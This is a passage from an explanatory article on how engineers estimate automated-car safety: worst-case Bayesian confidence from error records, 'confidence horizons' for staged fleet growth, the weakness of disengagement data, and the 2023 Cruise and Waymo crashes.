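Once real tests produce failures, the conclusion depends on what the engineers recorded. Salako and Muhammad examine a classifier that decides whether a car's safety monitor should intervene. It can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but some records count failures without distinguishing the two. They prove that the worst-case method may not allow for this missing detail, though an assessor might expect it to.

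In one example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the classifier makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions, and requires 95% confidence in a looser limit. The classifier makes 900 billion correct decisions and then one error, and the assessor's confidence in the looser limit falls below 95%. Restoring it to 95% takes about 10 billion further correct decisions if the record does not give the type of error, and about 10 trillion if it does.

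The detailed record leads to the more cautious answer because it permits a more damaging explanation of the observed error. In the worst case, a classifier that meets the target would almost never make that type of error, so seeing one is strong evidence that the classifier being assessed does not meet the target. The example assumes that each type of error occurs at a rate of at least one in 10¹⁵ decisions. Without such a minimum, a single error would reduce confidence to zero, and no amount of later success would restore it.

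When there are no errors, both records give the same result. If there are errors but their types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split of the errors into misses and false alarms, and using the lowest confidence. Their numbers illustrate the effect and are not any car's crash rate.

The type of error is sometimes hard to record. If a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented one. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, often by simulation, so even a record of real driving can contain a simulator's mistakes.

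### Letting the fleet grow

Staged release replaces one large claim with a series of smaller ones. Before each stage, engineers ask only whether the vehicles will probably get through the next period without an accident. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate the maximum length of that period, which they call the confidence horizon.

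In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some confidence that the vehicle has no dangerous design faults at all. Suppose this is 90%, and the vehicle has completed 1,000 trips without an accident. How likely is an accident in the next 5,000? The worst case is a faulty vehicle that is good enough to have survived so far but bad enough to fail soon. Here it has an accident about once in 2,700 trips, which gives it a 69% chance of completing the first 1,000 safely. The clean record reduces the probability that the vehicle is faulty from 10% to

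0.1 × 0.69 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) = 7.1%.

A faulty vehicle of this kind has an 84% chance of an accident in the next 5,000 trips. The probability that the vehicle is faulty is 0.071, so the total risk is 0.071 × 0.84, or 6%, which is the highest for any failure probability. With 92% prior confidence that the vehicle has no fault, the risk falls to about 5%, and the engineers can be 95% confident that there will be no accident over a future period five times as long as the past one.

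Bishop and colleagues measure that period in total use, so a growing fleet consumes it faster. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports five more. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, and the horizon is

√(5 + 1) − 1 = 1.45

times the period already completed, or about 17 months after the first year. A sudden increase in production shortens it further. In one example, quadrupling the rate after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5.

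For cars on public roads, confidence that there are no faults is unrealistic. Bishop and colleagues instead assume 80% confidence that accidents occur at most once in 100 million kilometres, and require 90% confidence that the next stage will be free of them. Each stage may then contain three times as much driving as all the earlier stages together:

| Month | Cars | Total driving by the end |
|---|---|---|
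| 1 | 1 | 10,000 km |
| 2 | 3 | 40,000 km |
| 3 | 9 | 130,000 km |

After the third month, the nine cars could continue for another 4.3 months. By then they would have driven about half a million kilometres, which provides almost no direct evidence about a rate of one accident in 100 million, so most of the confidence still comes from the initial belief. Bishop and colleagues say that the method does not create evidence from nothing, and that their approximation suits only about the first 100 car-months.

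The method has other limits. A single accident destroys all the confidence, which is reasonable in the first weeks but not after hundreds of millions of kilometres, when even a safe fleet will have had accidents. The vehicle and its surroundings must also stay the same. But developers often update their software, and each update needs a further argument that the new version is no worse. One test car can't sample every region where the fleet will later drive. The method therefore suits a truck in a mine better than a car sold to the public.

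Without a justified prior, a short run without crashes is weak evidence that a car is safe. A car that crashes on average once in 10,000 trips has about a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 without a crash. If the manufacturer expands the fleet on that evidence alone, other road users bear the risk that the car is unsafe.

### What the field record can test

Companies that test automated cars with a human supervisor often report disengagements, when the human takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to measure safety. Some drivers take over unnecessarily, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed. As the software improves, drivers may also become less attentive and less likely to intervene when they should. Even a steady fall in disengagements is weak evidence about the latest update, which may have made the car worse.

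Crashes of driverless cars are more direct evidence, but perception is only one of their causes. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the following month. Perception contributed to the dragging, because the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and did not keep track of the woman under the car. A test that ended at the collision would have missed this failure.

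Two months later, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. The cars' software detected the pickup but wrongly predicted where it would go, so an error model that only hides or displaces objects would not have reproduced the crashes. The crashes also show how failures cluster, since both cars mispredicted the path of the same unusual object.

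Neither case tests a forecast of the kind described here. Cruise estimated that, without the software fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, but it made that estimate after the crash. BMW published its method with altered numbers and no field figures to compare them with.

For a useful comparison, a company would need to publish its predicted rate of perception failures before release and then record failures by cause. Confirming a prediction of one severe failure in ten million hours would take about 30 million hours with no severe failures. Refuting it could take much less time, because if the prediction were right, the chance of two or more independent failures in the first million hours would be less than 0.5%.
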